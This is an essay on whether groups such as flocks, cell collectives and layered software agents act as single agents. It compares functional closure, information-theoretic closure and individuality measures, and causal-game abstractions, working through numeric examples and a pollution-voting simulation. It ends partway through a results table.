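Arnellos and Moreno think that only the jellyfish acts as a whole. A network of nerve cells carries and combines signals across its body, and the animal can swim, hunt, sting and flee. They conclude that a many-celled agent needs a regulatory centre, a subsystem that coordinates movement and runs partly independently of the slower processes of growth and metabolism. They mention flocks of birds and schools of fish among the doubtful cases.

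This seems to support a selector, though a jellyfish has no brain. Its nerve cells form a net that is denser in some places. If that net counts as a centre, then a centre is defined by its function and need not be in one place, so a selector could again be spread across a swarm.

*Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity* (Newman, Benítez and colleagues, 2025) sets a much looser standard, concluding that agency depends less strictly on organisation in many-celled organisms than in single cells. One of its main cases is *Trichoplax*, a tiny, flat sea animal (a placozoan) that has no specialised organs. Rapid contractions of its upper surface help it move and catch prey. The hair-like cilia on its underside, which move it, coordinate in a way that seems to rest on the same physical principle as a flock of birds.

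They also discuss the slime mould's slug, which has a front and back because different kinds of cell sort themselves into different parts. Their other examples are cells taken from embryos, which can navigate mazes towards nutrients, and biobots, which are small constructs of living cells. Natural selection is unlikely to have shaped the biobots' behaviour.

Strictly requiring a regulatory centre would exclude most of these. Arnellos and Moreno name placozoans and sponges as the exceptions among animals because these two groups lack the wide range of movements that other animals have. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much an agent must be able to do. Arnellos and Moreno look for varied, fast and flexible action. Newman and colleagues list several marks of agency, including maintaining a boundary, self-repair, and being able to respond to the same situation in more than one way.

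*Trichoplax* is the most useful case for thinking about flocks, since its cilia and the members of a flock may coordinate by the same means. If *Trichoplax* is an agent, a group can coordinate this way and still be one. But such coordination isn't enough to make a group an agent, and Newman and colleagues say that the collective effects of physics aren't agency by themselves. *Trichoplax* also has a body whose cells stick together and keep one another alive, which a flock lacks. On their view, a flock isn't an agent because its members don't maintain one another in this way. On Arnellos and Moreno's view, it also lacks a regulator. The second view is closer to functional closure, but it has trouble with *Trichoplax*, which most biologists would call one individual.

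### Closure by degrees

Closure may be a matter of degree, and Montévil and Mossio suggest measuring a "tendency to closure". Their method counts the dependencies inside a region of space as it grows outward from within one cell. If two cells have 10 dependencies each and share two more, the count rises to 10 at the edge of the first cell, stays there across the gap, rises to 20 in the second cell, and reaches 22 once the region includes the shared ones. The flat stretch marks the boundary between the cells, even though they depend on each other. In a flock, the count would rise steeply inside each bird and hardly at all between birds. Montévil and Mossio expect a film of bacteria to score lower than a single bacterium, and think the method could also compare an ant with its colony.

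*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) replaces the single question with four. Autonomy means that a system regenerates its own constraints while matter flows through it. Goal-directedness means that it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive. Agency requires it to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. Open-endedness is the ability to change the terms of its survival, such as what it can sense and do. Only some pairs of these properties can be ranked, so the paper rejects the idea of a ladder that systems climb. If this is right, a single threshold like the λ in the layered agent is the wrong thing to look for.

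*Biological agency*, by DiFrisco and Gawne, argues that the idea of organisms as agents whose behaviour ordinary mechanisms can't explain is theoretically unsound and has no support in current biology. López-Díaz and Gershenson, who also want claims of agency to be testable, reply with a workflow for investigating closure and a provisional list of measurable signs. Anyone who calls a system an agent should specify its organisation, the interventions that would support or undermine the claim, and the conditions under which the system survives. A diagram with a closed loop is only a hypothesis until someone has tested it on the material system over time.

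For the simplified cell, a researcher could block the enzymes that repair the membrane. If the loop is real, the membrane should weaken at its normal rate of wear, and enzymes should then leak out, slowing repair further. For starlings, the researcher could keep the birds from responding to one another and then examine their bodies, because their flight paths would change whether or not the flock had closure. Such experiments are a big improvement on arguing about whether flocks "really" have closure, but the list of signs is still provisional, and the theory does not yet give a score at which a system becomes an agent.

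### Who draws the boundary?

A persistent objection is that closure depends on the observer. Brown and Vittadello agree that a biochemist and an ecologist watching the same bird would draw very different graphs. Redrawing a graph more coarsely can even remove closure. For example, merging the membrane and the enzymes into one point called "cell" removes the cycle between them.

They reply that observers can't draw whatever arrows they like, because every arrow is a claim about a real dependency that an experiment can disprove. They add that a coarser graph is an acceptable summary of a finer one only if every cycle in the finer graph has a matching cycle in the coarser one, so the merged cell would need an arrow to itself.

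This deals with invented loops better than with the choice of where to stop. Most organisms rely on others, and if closure belongs only to the largest mutually dependent set, a person and the bacteria in her gut might form one closed system while the person alone didn't. Montévil and Mossio recognise this problem. Besides counting dependencies by region, they argue that closed systems can nest. A single cell in the wall of a blood vessel makes a negligible difference to blood flow, so the body depends on the tissue but hardly at all on that cell. The cell can then have its own closure inside the body's. This answer is reasonable for bodies. An observer must still judge what counts as negligible, but that affects the result much less than if closure were merely a way of looking at things.

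### From bodies to minds

The most damaging objection to the functional closure proposal concerns its move from physical to "psychological" self-maintenance. Closure mattered to biologists because it explained both why an organ exists and what it is supposed to do. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) apply it to the heart, which keeps the body alive by pumping blood and is in turn maintained by the body. A heart that stops pumping is therefore failing by a standard that comes from the body itself rather than from a designer.

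The layered agent has nothing like this. The video game guard's selector continues to exist even if it makes terrible choices, and those choices are terrible only by the standards of the programmer or the player. The guard's components don't maintain one another, so it meets the biological test no better than the starlings, which at least give each other some protection from falcons. The biology therefore can't support the claim that the guard is closed and the flock is open.

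Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, make a more general case against closure in software. They study clouds of charged dust in ionised gas, which can form spiral structures. The spirals channel the flow of gas, and the flow holds the spirals together. Hinrichs and colleagues don't claim that the dust is alive, and they admit that laboratory versions run on an external power supply. But a spiral disperses if the flow stops, whereas anyone can pause a program indefinitely and lose nothing. The researchers therefore give a population of self-copying programs a zero for physical closure, even though the programs pass on information to their copies.

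The ability to be paused doesn't separate programs from organisms as clearly as it seems to. Clinics freeze human embryos for years and thaw them successfully, and an embryo that survives freezing is still an organism. A better distinction is that a thawed embryo has to maintain itself or die, while a program on a running computer can sit idle without harm.

Rubin and colleagues go further and argue that no algorithm can fully capture closure, although computers can simulate many aspects of living things. One of their arguments is that no general method can check in finite time whether an arbitrary system closes all its loops. They base this on the halting problem, which shows that no general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop. This limit doesn't apply to every particular system. For example, a simple search for cycles always finishes on a finite graph with known arrows.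 Rubin and colleagues treat the wider question of whether Rosen was right about computation as unsettled.

Defenders of psychological closure could answer that the definition never mentions cells. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether some non-living systems are closed. A designer could also build an agent whose parts do wear out. Its plans might expire unless a memory component renews them, and the memory component might shut down unless a current plan calls on it. Deleting either part would then make the other fail, which an experimenter could test. Such an agent would have a loop of maintenance, although its designer would have chosen the rules of decay and the computer would still do the physical upkeep.

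They could also drop the appeal to biology and rely on their other claim, that events within a layer explain what the layer does. That claim doesn't require self-repair, and it may be closer to what people want to know when they ask whether a group acts as one. Even Hinrichs and colleagues, who insist on physical self-maintenance, measure closure largely by prediction. Their formula compares how well a system's own past predicts its future with how well its surroundings do, and it penalises systems with almost no outside contact. It doesn't measure whether the parts repair one another.

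## Mathematical tests of whether a group level is self-contained

The claim that events within a layer explain what the layer does is close to an assumption scientists often make about levels. In *Emergence*, a review of how wholes come to differ from their parts, McKenzie (2025) uses literary genres as an example. A critic can study the romantic novel without thinking about spelling, and the idea of a genre may not even depend on the language a book is written in.

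In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) express this assumption mathematically, using software as their model. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, whatever the individual electrons in the chip are doing. Rosas and colleagues ask when natural systems have a level like this.

### Predicting a group from its own past

Let X be the detailed state of the members, and let Z be a group-level description worked out from X, such as an average or a majority. One observer has watched only Z, and another has watched every member. Z is informationally closed if the better-informed observer can't forecast Z any better than the other one can:

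I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is mutual information, measured in bits. The equation has to hold however far ahead the observers look. The left side can never be larger than the right, because anyone who has watched the members can work out Z.

Suppose a group has three members, each in state 0 or 1, and Z is the majority. In a group of copiers, each member matches the current majority at the next step with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The majority persists if at least two members match it, which has probability

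0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

The forecast is the same after a 3–0 split as after a 2–1 split, because copiers respond only to the majority. Knowing the split doesn't improve the forecast, so Z is closed.

In a group of loners, each member ignores the others and keeps its own state with probability 0.9. After a 3–0 split the majority again persists with probability 0.972. After a 2–1 split it persists if both of its members stay, or if one leaves and the dissenter comes over:

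0.9² + (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.81 + 0.018 = 0.828.

An observer who knows the split can therefore forecast better than one who knows only the majority, so Z isn't closed.

The loners only narrowly fail the test, though. In the long run, they are split 2–1 three-quarters of the time, and the current majority provides about 0.43 bits of information about the next one, compared with about 0.46 from full knowledge of the members. Watching the majority for longer narrows this gap slightly, because a majority that has lasted is more likely to be unanimous, but never closes it. Real groups will rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so anyone who applies it to animals has to decide how large a gap matters.

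The copiers pass, but they make a poor agent. All they do is copy their own majority, much as birds in a flock copy one another's direction. No part of the group gathers the three states and issues one decision, so by the standards of the functional closure proposal the copiers are an open collective. (A real flock might do worse on the test than the copiers. Birds respond to the birds near them, so the positions of the dissenters could matter as well as their number.)

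### Causal and computational closure

Informational closure concerns prediction, but Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure. Their test sorts the members' possible histories into classes, with two histories in the same class if they lead to the same forecast for the group. It then sorts the group level's histories in the same way. The level is causally closed if the two sets of classes match one to one. For the copiers, both sortings give two classes, majority 0 and majority 1. The loners' histories fall into four classes, one for each possible number of 1s, and the record of majorities isn't enough to tell which class a history belongs to.

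Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure and informational closure are equivalent. This is less surprising given that both rest on forecasts. A good forecast doesn't have to identify a cause, since a barometer can predict a storm but moving its needle won't start one. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their classes show what an intervention would do only if X includes everything relevant. Otherwise causal closure is a best guess from the available data, as it would usually be with animals.

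Their third notion, computational closure, compares a machine for the group level with one for its members. To build such a machine, we sort a process's histories by what they imply for its future. Each class of histories becomes a state, and the machine moves from state to state as new observations arrive. These machines are called ε-machines (epsilon-machines) in computational mechanics. A group level is computationally closed if its ε-machine is the members' ε-machine with some states merged.

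When Z depends only on the members' current state, causal closure implies computational closure. Rosas and colleagues show that the converse fails, using a four-state process that we can picture as a committee. Every day the committee tosses a fair coin to choose A or B, but it announces the result a day late. Outsiders see a random string of letters, which a machine with one state can describe. Any machine reduces to one state if we merge all its states, so the announcements are computationally closed. But they aren't informationally closed, because the members always know the next day's announcement, which is one bit of information that outsiders lack. A test of whether a group is self-contained should therefore check for informational closure, since the committee passes the computational test even though its members hold all the useful information.

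When the members' next state depends only on their current one, they form a Markov chain, and the group level can be tested without comparing every possible history. The chain is strongly lumpable if the group level is also a Markov chain, with the same probabilities, wherever the members start. This holds exactly when all the detailed states that share a value of Z have the same total probability of moving to each value of Z. The copiers pass because all four arrangements with a majority of 1s lead to another majority of 1s with probability 0.972. The loners fail because 0.972 and 0.828 differ. The committee is only weakly lumpable, so its announcements form a Markov chain for some starting conditions but not for others.

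Strong lumpability guarantees informational closure for a chain that has stable statistics, can reach all its states and has no fixed cycle. Some levels are closed without being lumpable, because closure lets an observer use the group's whole past. For example, suppose a sign shows A, A, B, B in a repeating cycle. An observer who has seen only one A can't tell which letter comes next, but seeing two letters in a row is always enough, so the sign's own past predicts it perfectly.

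### Closed levels that nobody would call agents

*Software in the natural world* includes a case study of the Ehrenfest model, a textbook model of gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of n molecules, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability q. Let Z be the number of molecules in the left chamber. When Z = z, it falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. For example, if 30 of 40 molecules are on the left and q = 1, Z falls with probability 0.75, regardless of which 30 they are.

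So the count is closed, and a physicist can follow 41 possible counts instead of about 1.1 trillion arrangements. But the molecules in this model do not affect one another.

The loners also have a closed level. Their majority isn't closed, but the number of members in state 1 is, because an observer who knows that number can't predict its future any better by also knowing which members are in state 1. A group can therefore have a self-contained level even if its members never interact.

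*Symmetry as a common origin of hierarchical emergence and abstraction* (Rosas, 2026) explains why this happens so easily. If exchanging any two members leaves all the probabilities unchanged, the count is always closed. This closure comes from the members being alike and needs no organisation among them. Functional closure is supposed to pick out layers of parts with different roles, but a crowd of identical members with no structure is among the systems that satisfy the equation most easily. This is a serious problem for using the equation as a test of functional closure.

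A level can also pass the test trivially. A description that never changes, such as "this flock consists of starlings", is closed because there is nothing to predict. Pure noise is also closed, because if Z records a fresh coin toss at each step, neither observer can predict it and both sides of the equation are 0.

Rosas and colleagues classify the constant and the coin as computationally trivial because each has a machine with only one state. That criterion doesn't exclude the gas, whose machine has a state for every count, or refugees in a simulation. Rosas and colleagues discuss a model in which people move between locations, and under certain conditions the numbers at each location form a closed level. Aid planners could use those numbers without following each person, but nobody would conclude that the refugees are one agent.

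Another of their case studies, the Hopfield network, is a better candidate. It is a simple model of memory in which many neurons, each on or off, settle into one of several stored patterns. The group-level description is the network's overlap with each pattern, which is the share of neurons that match the pattern minus the share that don't. If 300 of 400 neurons match a stored letter R, the overlap with R is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Each neuron's input depends only on these overlaps, so they are closed, and an observer who knows them gains nothing from inspecting single neurons.

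Rosas tested this on networks of 400 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. He measured how well different group-level descriptions predicted their own value at the end of a 250-step run. Descriptions based on the symmetries of the patterns predicted this much better than random descriptions with the same number of values.

In a typical run, all the overlaps start low and one ends up dominating. Selfridge's decision demon does something similar when it picks the loudest letter, except that no separate part of the Hopfield network does the picking. The network therefore supports the view that selection can be spread across the parts. But the gas is just as closed, so the network looks more like an agent because of the competition with a single winner, which the equation doesn't measure.

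### Closure towards the surroundings

The test so far compares a group with its own members. Non-trivial informational closure, which Nils Bertschinger and colleagues introduced in 2006, is an older and stricter idea that compares a system with its surroundings. According to *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (2020), they started from cognitive systems, which they assumed could reduce the flow of information from the environment by modelling that environment. For example, someone who knows the bus timetable learns little from seeing the bus arrive.

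Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, set out the definition. Let S be the system's current state, S′ its next state and E the current state of its environment. The information flowing in is I(S′; E | S), which is how much the environment improves a forecast of the system for someone who already knows S. The system is closed if this flow is 0. A sealed box meets that condition trivially, so they measure non-trivial closure, or NTIC, as

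NTIC = I(S′; E) − I(S′; E | S).

The first term is all the information the environment carries about the system's future, and the second is the part that the system's own state doesn't already provide. A constant, a coin and an isolated gas all score 0 because the environment carries no information about their futures.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, use the same ingredients to look for individuals without assuming in advance that they have membranes or reproduce. They hold that an individual is something that carries information from its past into its future, that it can do so to a greater or lesser degree, and that individuals can contain other individuals. They define three quantities:

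- Organismal individuality is I(S′; S), or how well the system predicts itself.
- Colonial individuality is I(S′; S | E), or how much the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- Environmental determination is I(S′; E | S), the same inward flow that Chang and colleagues use.

NTIC equals organismal individuality minus colonial individuality. The table shows the differences using simple two-state devices, with values in bits. Day and night alternate at every step unless a coin decides.

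| Device | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock in step with day and night | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock started at a random time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Light sensor that copies day and night | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Light sensor that copies a light switched by coin toss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp whose button someone presses on a coin toss | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each press reverses the lamp's state, so the lamp acts as an exclusive-or, and the resulting synergy makes NTIC negative. The lamp also gets the highest colonial score possible for a device with two states. Krakauer and colleagues could fairly reply that one bit is very little individuality, but the score still doesn't distinguish a colony from a lamp.

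It seems unsettled which measure should be high for a colony. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) expects a colony to have high NTIC. In the 2020 version, a colony has high I(S′; S | E), which is subtracted to get NTIC. A swarm of bees could therefore score well under one version and badly under the other.

### Copying, modelling and where an individual ends

The clock that stays synchronised with day and night has the same scores as the sensor that copies them, although only the clock contains anything like a model. Chang and colleagues recognise this problem, which they call passive adaptation. They argue that copying works less well in realistic settings, where a system detects only part of its environment and its sensors are noisy. Modelling can then achieve a higher NTIC than copying.

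Putting both devices in a dark cupboard would separate them more directly, because the clock would continue to alternate and the sensor would stop. Doubrovinski's *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) bases a definition of individuals on this kind of intervention, using cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. The paper starts from the puzzle that two exact copies of a pattern have the same contents, so no measure of their contents can tell them apart. But a change to one copy affects that copy's future and need not affect the other's.

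In Doubrovinski's definition, a region passes its influence to a later region if a short program can locate the later region and if, for at least three-quarters of the possible changes to the earlier region, someone could work out the change from the contents of the later one. The two regions are separate if, for at least three-quarters of the changes, the later region reveals almost nothing about the change. For one simple rule, he proves that a square pattern with sides of q cells splits into four separate individuals by step q.

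By this definition, two flocks flying in exactly the same way would still be two if startling a bird in one had no effect on the other. This is a sensible way to count groups, and it needs no theory of agency. But it doesn't explain what makes a group an agent, since the patterns on the grid also count as individuals and have no goals.

The measures that Krakauer and colleagues use can't draw such boundaries on their own. Organismal and colonial individuality never fall when an observer adds something to the system, so two flocks together always score at least as high as either one alone. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest penalising size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* adapts their idea to groups of species, counting a group as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if any addition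 makes the prediction worse. Raw information can't fall as the group grows, so this test only works with a score that penalises size, and the choice of penalty affects where the individual ends.

Searching for the best boundary also takes a lot of computation. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment. Ten variables give 1,022 divisions, and forty give about 1.1 trillion.

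### A measurement in living cells

In *Community First Theory*, Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026) measured NTIC in *Tetrahymena*, a swimming single-celled organism. They kept the cells in round chambers less than a millimetre wide and tracked each population as it grew from one cell to eight. They used each cell's kinetic energy, calculated from its speed, as its state, and the average kinetic energy of the other cells in the chamber as its environment.

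Of 105 cells, 97% had clearly positive NTIC soon after division, 38% in the middle of their lives, and 75% before the next division. The NTIC values were small, averaging about 0.03 bits in the middle phase.

Ikegami and colleagues call a cell "information-closed" when its NTIC is near 0 but its movement still correlates with that of the others. Such a cell isn't closed by the definition that Chang and colleagues use, because an NTIC of 0 means that everything the neighbours reveal about the cell's future is information that the cell's own state didn't contain.

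*Community First Theory* interprets the near-zero values as agency moving to the individual cell. Ikegami's slides, *Collective Intelligence in LLM Agents*, interpret the same result in the same organism as prediction moving from the cells to the collective. These are opposite conclusions about which level is the agent, so even if the measurements are sound, NTIC alone can't settle the question.

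### Checking a layered agent

Chang and colleagues combine the two kinds of closure by looking for a process that is closed to all the microscopic detail in the world and also has positive NTIC towards its environment. They propose this as a theory of consciousness, but someone who doesn't accept that theory could still use the combination as a test of group-level organisation.

Taken literally, this test is too strict for agents. "All the microscopic detail" includes what happens outside the system, so any system that can be surprised fails. The video game guard who hears an unexpected noise and raises the alarm has received information that wasn't in the guard's own state. Agents have to sense their surroundings, so a fair test should treat the inputs as known and include only the microscopic detail of the parts inside.

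For the layered agent in the functional closure proposal, the top layer consists of the proposals that reach the selector and the actions it chooses. A suitable condition is then

I(details below; next state of the top layer | past of the top layer, inputs) = 0.

Once an observer knows what the top layer has done so far and what the agent has sensed, looking inside the components doesn't improve the forecast. This is an exact version of the weaker claim that was still supported earlier, that knowing how the models produced their proposals doesn't further explain the choice.

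Suppose the guard's alarm model has a hidden level of suspicion, which is set at random to high or low, with equal probability, before each noise. The guard raises the alarm with probability 0.9 if suspicion is high and 0.1 if it is low. An observer who sees only the top layer sees the alarm half the time, so they have 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the guard will raise it. An observer who can also see the suspicion has only 0.47 bits. This lower-level detail removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so the top layer isn't closed.

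A designer could fix this by making the alarm model send its suspicion level to the selector before the noise occurs. The suspicion level would then be part of the top layer, and the details of the components would add nothing. But a designer who keeps doing this will eventually copy everything from the components into the top layer, which makes that layer trivially closed. The condition is therefore only interesting if the top layer is much simpler than the components.

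Closure also holds automatically if the components have no memory of their own. When a fixed program responds only to its current input, that input determines all its internal details except any fresh randomness, which can't improve a forecast made in advance. If the language models in the planned Concordia simulation keep no private records, and the observer knows everything they receive, their top layers will be closed whether there are two levels or ten. Testing for closure would therefore give an experimenter no information about λ, the number of levels at which interiority is supposed to appear.

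A selector that tosses a coin also passes the closure condition, as does one that always follows the alarm model. The condition therefore needs to be combined with the earlier check on selectors, which tests whether the action changes when the strength of one proposal is varied. Together they require that the proposals affect the action and that whatever lies behind the proposals has no further effect on it. A coin-tossing selector fails the check on selectors, and the guard with hidden suspicion fails the closure condition. A guard passes both tests if its selector weighs both proposals and nothing is hidden behind them.

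Rosas and colleagues warn that their theory isn't straightforward to use on data from large systems, because the machines are difficult to estimate. A practical substitute would be to train one program to predict the agent's actions from the top layer and the inputs, train another that also uses data from inside the components, and compare their accuracy on new cases. If the second program is reliably more accurate, the layer isn't closed. If it is no more accurate, the layer may be closed, or the components may contain useful information that a better program would find.

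## Treating a group as one decision-maker: causal models and a voting simulation

A simpler approach, the behavioural criterion, counts a group as an agent if someone can predict what it does by modelling it as one rational decision-maker. The criterion ignores how the group's parts are organised, which makes it a rival to functional closure.

### Agents made of agents

The criterion comes from Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behavior by supposing it has beliefs and desires. Dennett also described a physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and a design stance, which relies on what something is built to do. For example, a person who sets an alarm clock expects it to ring without knowing how it works.

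Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* applies the three stances to agents made up of other agents, such as a corporation and its departments. The post is an edited conversation with the AI model Claude, which suggested that attributing goals to an ant colony or a corporation may well predict its behaviour better than tracking its members would, while a random crowd is probably easier to predict from individual behaviour and the physics of crowds. Kulveit agreed, and said he is interested in systems where it is useful to treat both the whole and the parts as agents. He admits he has no satisfactory account of what separates such a "superagent" from agents that merely happen to be together.

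He also wants a mathematical theory in which a group and its members are the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract wouldn't satisfy him, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should describe conflict between levels, such as a corporation that tries to make its employees more loyal, or a group that gains agency at its members' expense.

A reader's comment on Kulveit's post sketches a toy model. Two players each choose heads, tails or a fair coin toss. A choice can count as intended if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. If both players toss, either player's toss can count as intended, because she might want the results to differ and believe that the other player will copy any side she picks. Picking heads or tails would then certainly lose, while tossing wins half the time.

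The pair, however, has no joint intent, which shows that a group can lack intent even when each member has it. Two tosses produce the four possible results with equal probability, so their value to the pair is the average value of those results. That average can't exceed the value of the best result, so the pair could always do at least as well by choosing that result.

The toy model's test for joint intent is also too easy to pass. If both players pick heads, the pair counts as having joint intent, even if the players have never met, because that choice is the best one for the goal "both heads."

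### Goals that come too cheaply

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes a system by the probability of each action it might take after each series of inputs. It then looks for an imagined environment and a goal for which those actions would be the best possible. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, so finding a goal that fits a flock is no evidence that the flock is an agent. An interpretation of this kind can uniquely specify a system if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it always acts the same way after the same inputs.

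Requiring the interpretation to stay consistent over time does little to rule out trivial interpretations. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a system acts optimally for some beliefs and some goal, it will still do so after new observations, as long as the beliefs follow the usual rules of probability and assume that the goal hasn't yet been achieved. For example, someone who sends distress signals and can't tell whether anyone has received them has reason to plan for the case in which nobody has. The result can fail for systems with limited memory.

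One response is to look inside the system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical workings are consistent with holding beliefs about hidden facts and acting optimally on them. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation.) This test is stricter than one based on behaviour alone, because the system's internal states have to work as beliefs.

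*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) still focuses on what a system does, but adds experiments. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the flow perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would adapt if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

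Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse learns this, a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. It would also switch if the ice became so slippery that it usually went the wrong way.

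A thermostat is a harder case. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an installed thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently.

### From many agents to one

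Jørgensen and colleagues extend this approach to groups. They start with a causal game, a diagram in which some of the points are decisions and arrows show what affects what. Every decision has a policy, the rule that produces it. For the mouse, "go right" is a decision, and "go wherever the cheese is more likely to be" is a policy.

A rationality relation lists, for every situation, the policies that would be rational for an agent with a given goal. The main one is best response, which lists every policy that does as well as possible given what everyone else is doing. A decision-maker is an agent, relative to a goal and a rationality relation, if its policy is on the list in every situation. It is a non-trivial agent if its policy also differs between at least two situations. This excludes the rock, whose "policy" is the same whatever the pipe is like.

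The last step is to replace the members with a single decision-maker and check that the simpler model gives the same results. This requires translating both the members' states and any change an experimenter might make to them into group-level terms. Suppose the experimenter taxes some citizens of a country. She could work out how each citizen responds and then summarise the result for the country, or she could translate the tax into a change in the country's goals and work out how the country responds. If the two routes always give the same probabilities, the simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one. Causal closure, discussed earlier, requires only that the group's state predict its own future as well as the members' states do, whereas here the group must also respond to changes as an agent with a goal would.

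Whether a group acts as one agent can depend on how its members reason, even when they all want the same thing. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each get 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if they differ. They are like two friends who want to meet and prefer the same café but can't contact each other. If each expects the other to go to the worse café, neither gains by going to the better one alone, so they could meet at either café when each makes the best response to the other's choice. A single agent in control of both friends would always send them to the better café, so the one-agent model isn't an abstraction of the pair. It becomes one if each friend chooses as though the other will respond to her choice.

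### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic systems are a common design in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks an action. The actor's goal is to get a high estimate from the critic, and the critic's goal is to estimate accurately. Neither has reward as its goal, but the system as a whole seems to pursue it.

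Suppose action A leads to a good state of the world with probability 0.2 and action B does so with probability 0.7. Otherwise they lead to a bad state. The good state pays a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic gives these estimates:

- Action A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- Action B: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The actor picks B. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the estimates become 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, so the actor switches to A. In both cases, the pair picks the action that actually brings more reward on average.

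This solves a puzzle about incentives. The whole system seems to have a reason to influence the state of the world, since its reward depends on that state. But when researchers applied a standard graphical test for incentives to the actor and the critic, the test indicated that neither did. Kenton and colleagues had suggested drawing the pair as a single agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this diagram is an abstraction of the two-part system, with reward as the single agent's goal.

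The proof assumes a critic that predicts as well as possible. If the critic overrated action A by 0.5 in the original example, A would score 0.76 and the actor would pick it, even though B brings more reward. The pair would no longer be an agent whose goal is reward. Real critics have to learn their estimates, so real actor-critic systems will fit the one-agent model only approximately, especially early in training.

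### Ruling out a group agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out group agency. If all the members behind a group's decision follow fixed rules, which stay the same however the rest of the world works, then the group isn't a non-trivial agent, provided that the group-level model meets two conditions. Every change in the model must correspond to some possible change among the members and their surroundings, and the model must preserve every distinction in the information that feeds into the decision.

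By the first condition, any two situations in the group-level model each match a situation at the members' level. The members' rules are the same in both, so the members respond identically to identical information. Since the group-level model doesn't merge any of that information, the group's policy is also the same in both. This holds for any two situations, so the group's policy never changes, and the group can't be a non-trivial agent, whose policy has to change.

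The condition about information is needed because merging can make a group seem to adapt when it hasn't. For example, suppose starlings always flee from hawks and never from gulls, but a group-level model records only "large bird nearby". If most of the hawks leave and gulls arrive, the flock will flee from large birds less often, so its policy will seem to have changed even though every starling still follows the same rule.

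A fixed rule can produce varied behaviour, so the theorem covers more than rigid objects. If every bird in a computer model steers by one unchanging formula and the two conditions hold, the flock isn't a non-trivial agent. Real birds may learn from experience, so we can't apply the theorem to them without evidence about how they learn. Jørgensen and colleagues present the theorem as a first example of its kind. A fuller theory would have to cover approximate models and summaries that lose information, which include most useful descriptions of animal groups.

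### Countries that vote on pollution

To see how well one-agent models work when they are only approximate, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If q is a country's own pollution and Q is the world total, a citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where a reflects the benefit of polluting, and b and d reflect the costs of national and global pollution. These numbers differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers intervened by lowering a for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

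In the simpler model each country is one agent with a utility of the same form, but with a single set of national values: Aq − Bq² − DQ². Such a country does best by choosing

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q,

so it pollutes less when the world total rises. A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in A/B for each country. It trained on 1,000 simulated interventions, and the researchers tested it on 500 others.

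The simulation compared three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG), citizens report their preferences, payments make it in their interest to be honest, and the country adopts the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

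To illustrate the difference, suppose a country has three citizens whose ideal levels are 2, 4 and 9, and each citizen's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal. The table gives the level each mechanism would choose for this country, followed by the results of the simulation. The errors are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the outcome without any intervention.

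| Mechanism | Choice in the example | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 5 | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 4 | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
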